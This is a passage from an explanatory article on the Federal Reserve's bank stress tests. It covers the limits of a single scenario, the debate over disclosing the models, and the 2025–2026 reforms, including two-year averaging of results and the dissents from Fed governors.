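Critics object that one scenario covers only one kind of trouble. Interest rates fall in both scenarios in the table, which raises the value of bonds that banks already own. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. It hadn't yet taken part in a stress test, but a scenario with falling rates would have made those bonds look like a strength. The Fed applies the worst-case rule to a table like the oil company's, but with only one scenario, so the rule protects banks only if the actual danger resembles that scenario.

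More scenarios would help, but if each bank's capital requirement were based on its worst result, every added scenario would raise requirements. The Fed would have to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before banks no longer need to hold capital against it. It currently makes that judgement by choosing how severe to make the scenario, without stating a probability.

Banks have complained more about the models. If the Fed's model projected credit card losses of 19.1% instead of 17.1%, the imaginary bank's projected losses would rise by $400 million and its capital requirement by 0.4 points, even though the bank itself hadn't changed. In 2026 the projected loss rate on business loans ranged from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another. A bank with a very high rate would want to know whether its borrowers or the model explained it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said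 that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", according to RegReport's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025).

The argument for secrecy is that banks could otherwise adjust their holdings to suit the test. In a notice on disclosure, the Federal Reserve acknowledged a warning that too much detail would let firms reverse-engineer the test. Suppose that two groups of business loans would both lose 9% in a real recession, but the model predicts losses of 9% for the first group and 5% for the second. If the imaginary bank moves $10 billion from the first group to the second, its modelled losses fall by $400 million and its requirement falls by 0.4 points, with no change in its actual risk. If many banks make the same move, they all become exposed to the same mistake in the model.

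Secrecy is only a partial defence, because banks can learn much about the models from each year's results. In 2019 the Federal Reserve (2019) began to publish much more about them and said it could still test banks independently. Disclosure also helps outsiders find errors like the one in the example, so its effect on safety depends on whether the Fed corrects such errors faster than banks exploit them.

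### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would make the test more transparent and its results less volatile, citing changes in administrative law. Bank groups sued it the same month. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports Bowman's complaint that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable. In October 2025 the Fed asked for public comment on its models, its rules for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios. Supporters on the Fed's board argued in statements published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that this would give banks confidence in the test's fairness and help the Fed improve its models.

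That timetable gave banks a new chance to prepare. They saw the proposed 2026 scenarios in late October, and the Fed started the test from their capital ratios at the end of December. A bank could have spent the two months in between selling the assets that would lose the most under the scenario.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. The Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) adds that banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks a year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This partly answers the criticism that the test has only one scenario, though the recession will still follow a single path. The rules also change the test's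 calendar. If the Fed now takes its snapshot of the banks before it publishes the scenarios, the banks would lose the opportunity to prepare.

From 2028 the Fed will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The combined capital ratio fell by 2.8 points in the 2024 test and by 1.8 in 2025, and a one-point difference between years makes it hard for a bank to plan. The Fed expects its reforms to halve the yearly volatility of the requirements without materially changing their overall level.

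Simple statistics gives the same figure for averaging if the results vary randomly around a stable level. Write xₜ for the result in year t and σ for its standard deviation. The change from one year to the next, xₜ − xₜ₋₁, has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. The two-year average changes by

(xₜ − xₜ₋₂) / 2

which has a standard deviation of 0.71σ, exactly half as much.

If the changes in a bank's results are lasting, however, averaging reduces the volatility by only 29% and delays a response that should be immediate. A bank whose risks add two points to its result would see its buffer rise by one point in the first year and another a year later. Averaging is therefore better suited to noise in the models and scenarios than to real changes in risk, and the Fed can't always tell the two apart.

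Fed governor Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. In February, Barr (2026) had argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that public comment on the models would make the test stagnate, and cited the frozen buffers as an example. Governor Lisa Cook thought the freeze was needed to preserve the test's credibility, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

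Barr has a strong point about the purpose of a scenario. Supervisors looking for hidden weaknesses want to change the scenario often and surprise the banks, while a bank facing a legal requirement can reasonably ask for notice and stable rules. Changes that improve the test as a regulation therefore make the Fed less likely to find those weaknesses. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the think tank Better Markets, went further, reportedly calling the test an increasingly hollow exercise. He wanted supervisors to stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find vulnerabilities and challenge banks' assumptions.

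According to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*, Barr favours non-binding stress tests combined with higher minimum capital requirements. The Fed could then use many scenarios, including ones with rising interest rates, and banks would gain little by tailoring themselves to any one of them. But the Fed would have to persuade banks to act on the results. At Shell, only about a third of the decision centres acted on the scenarios, even though the planners had top management's attention.
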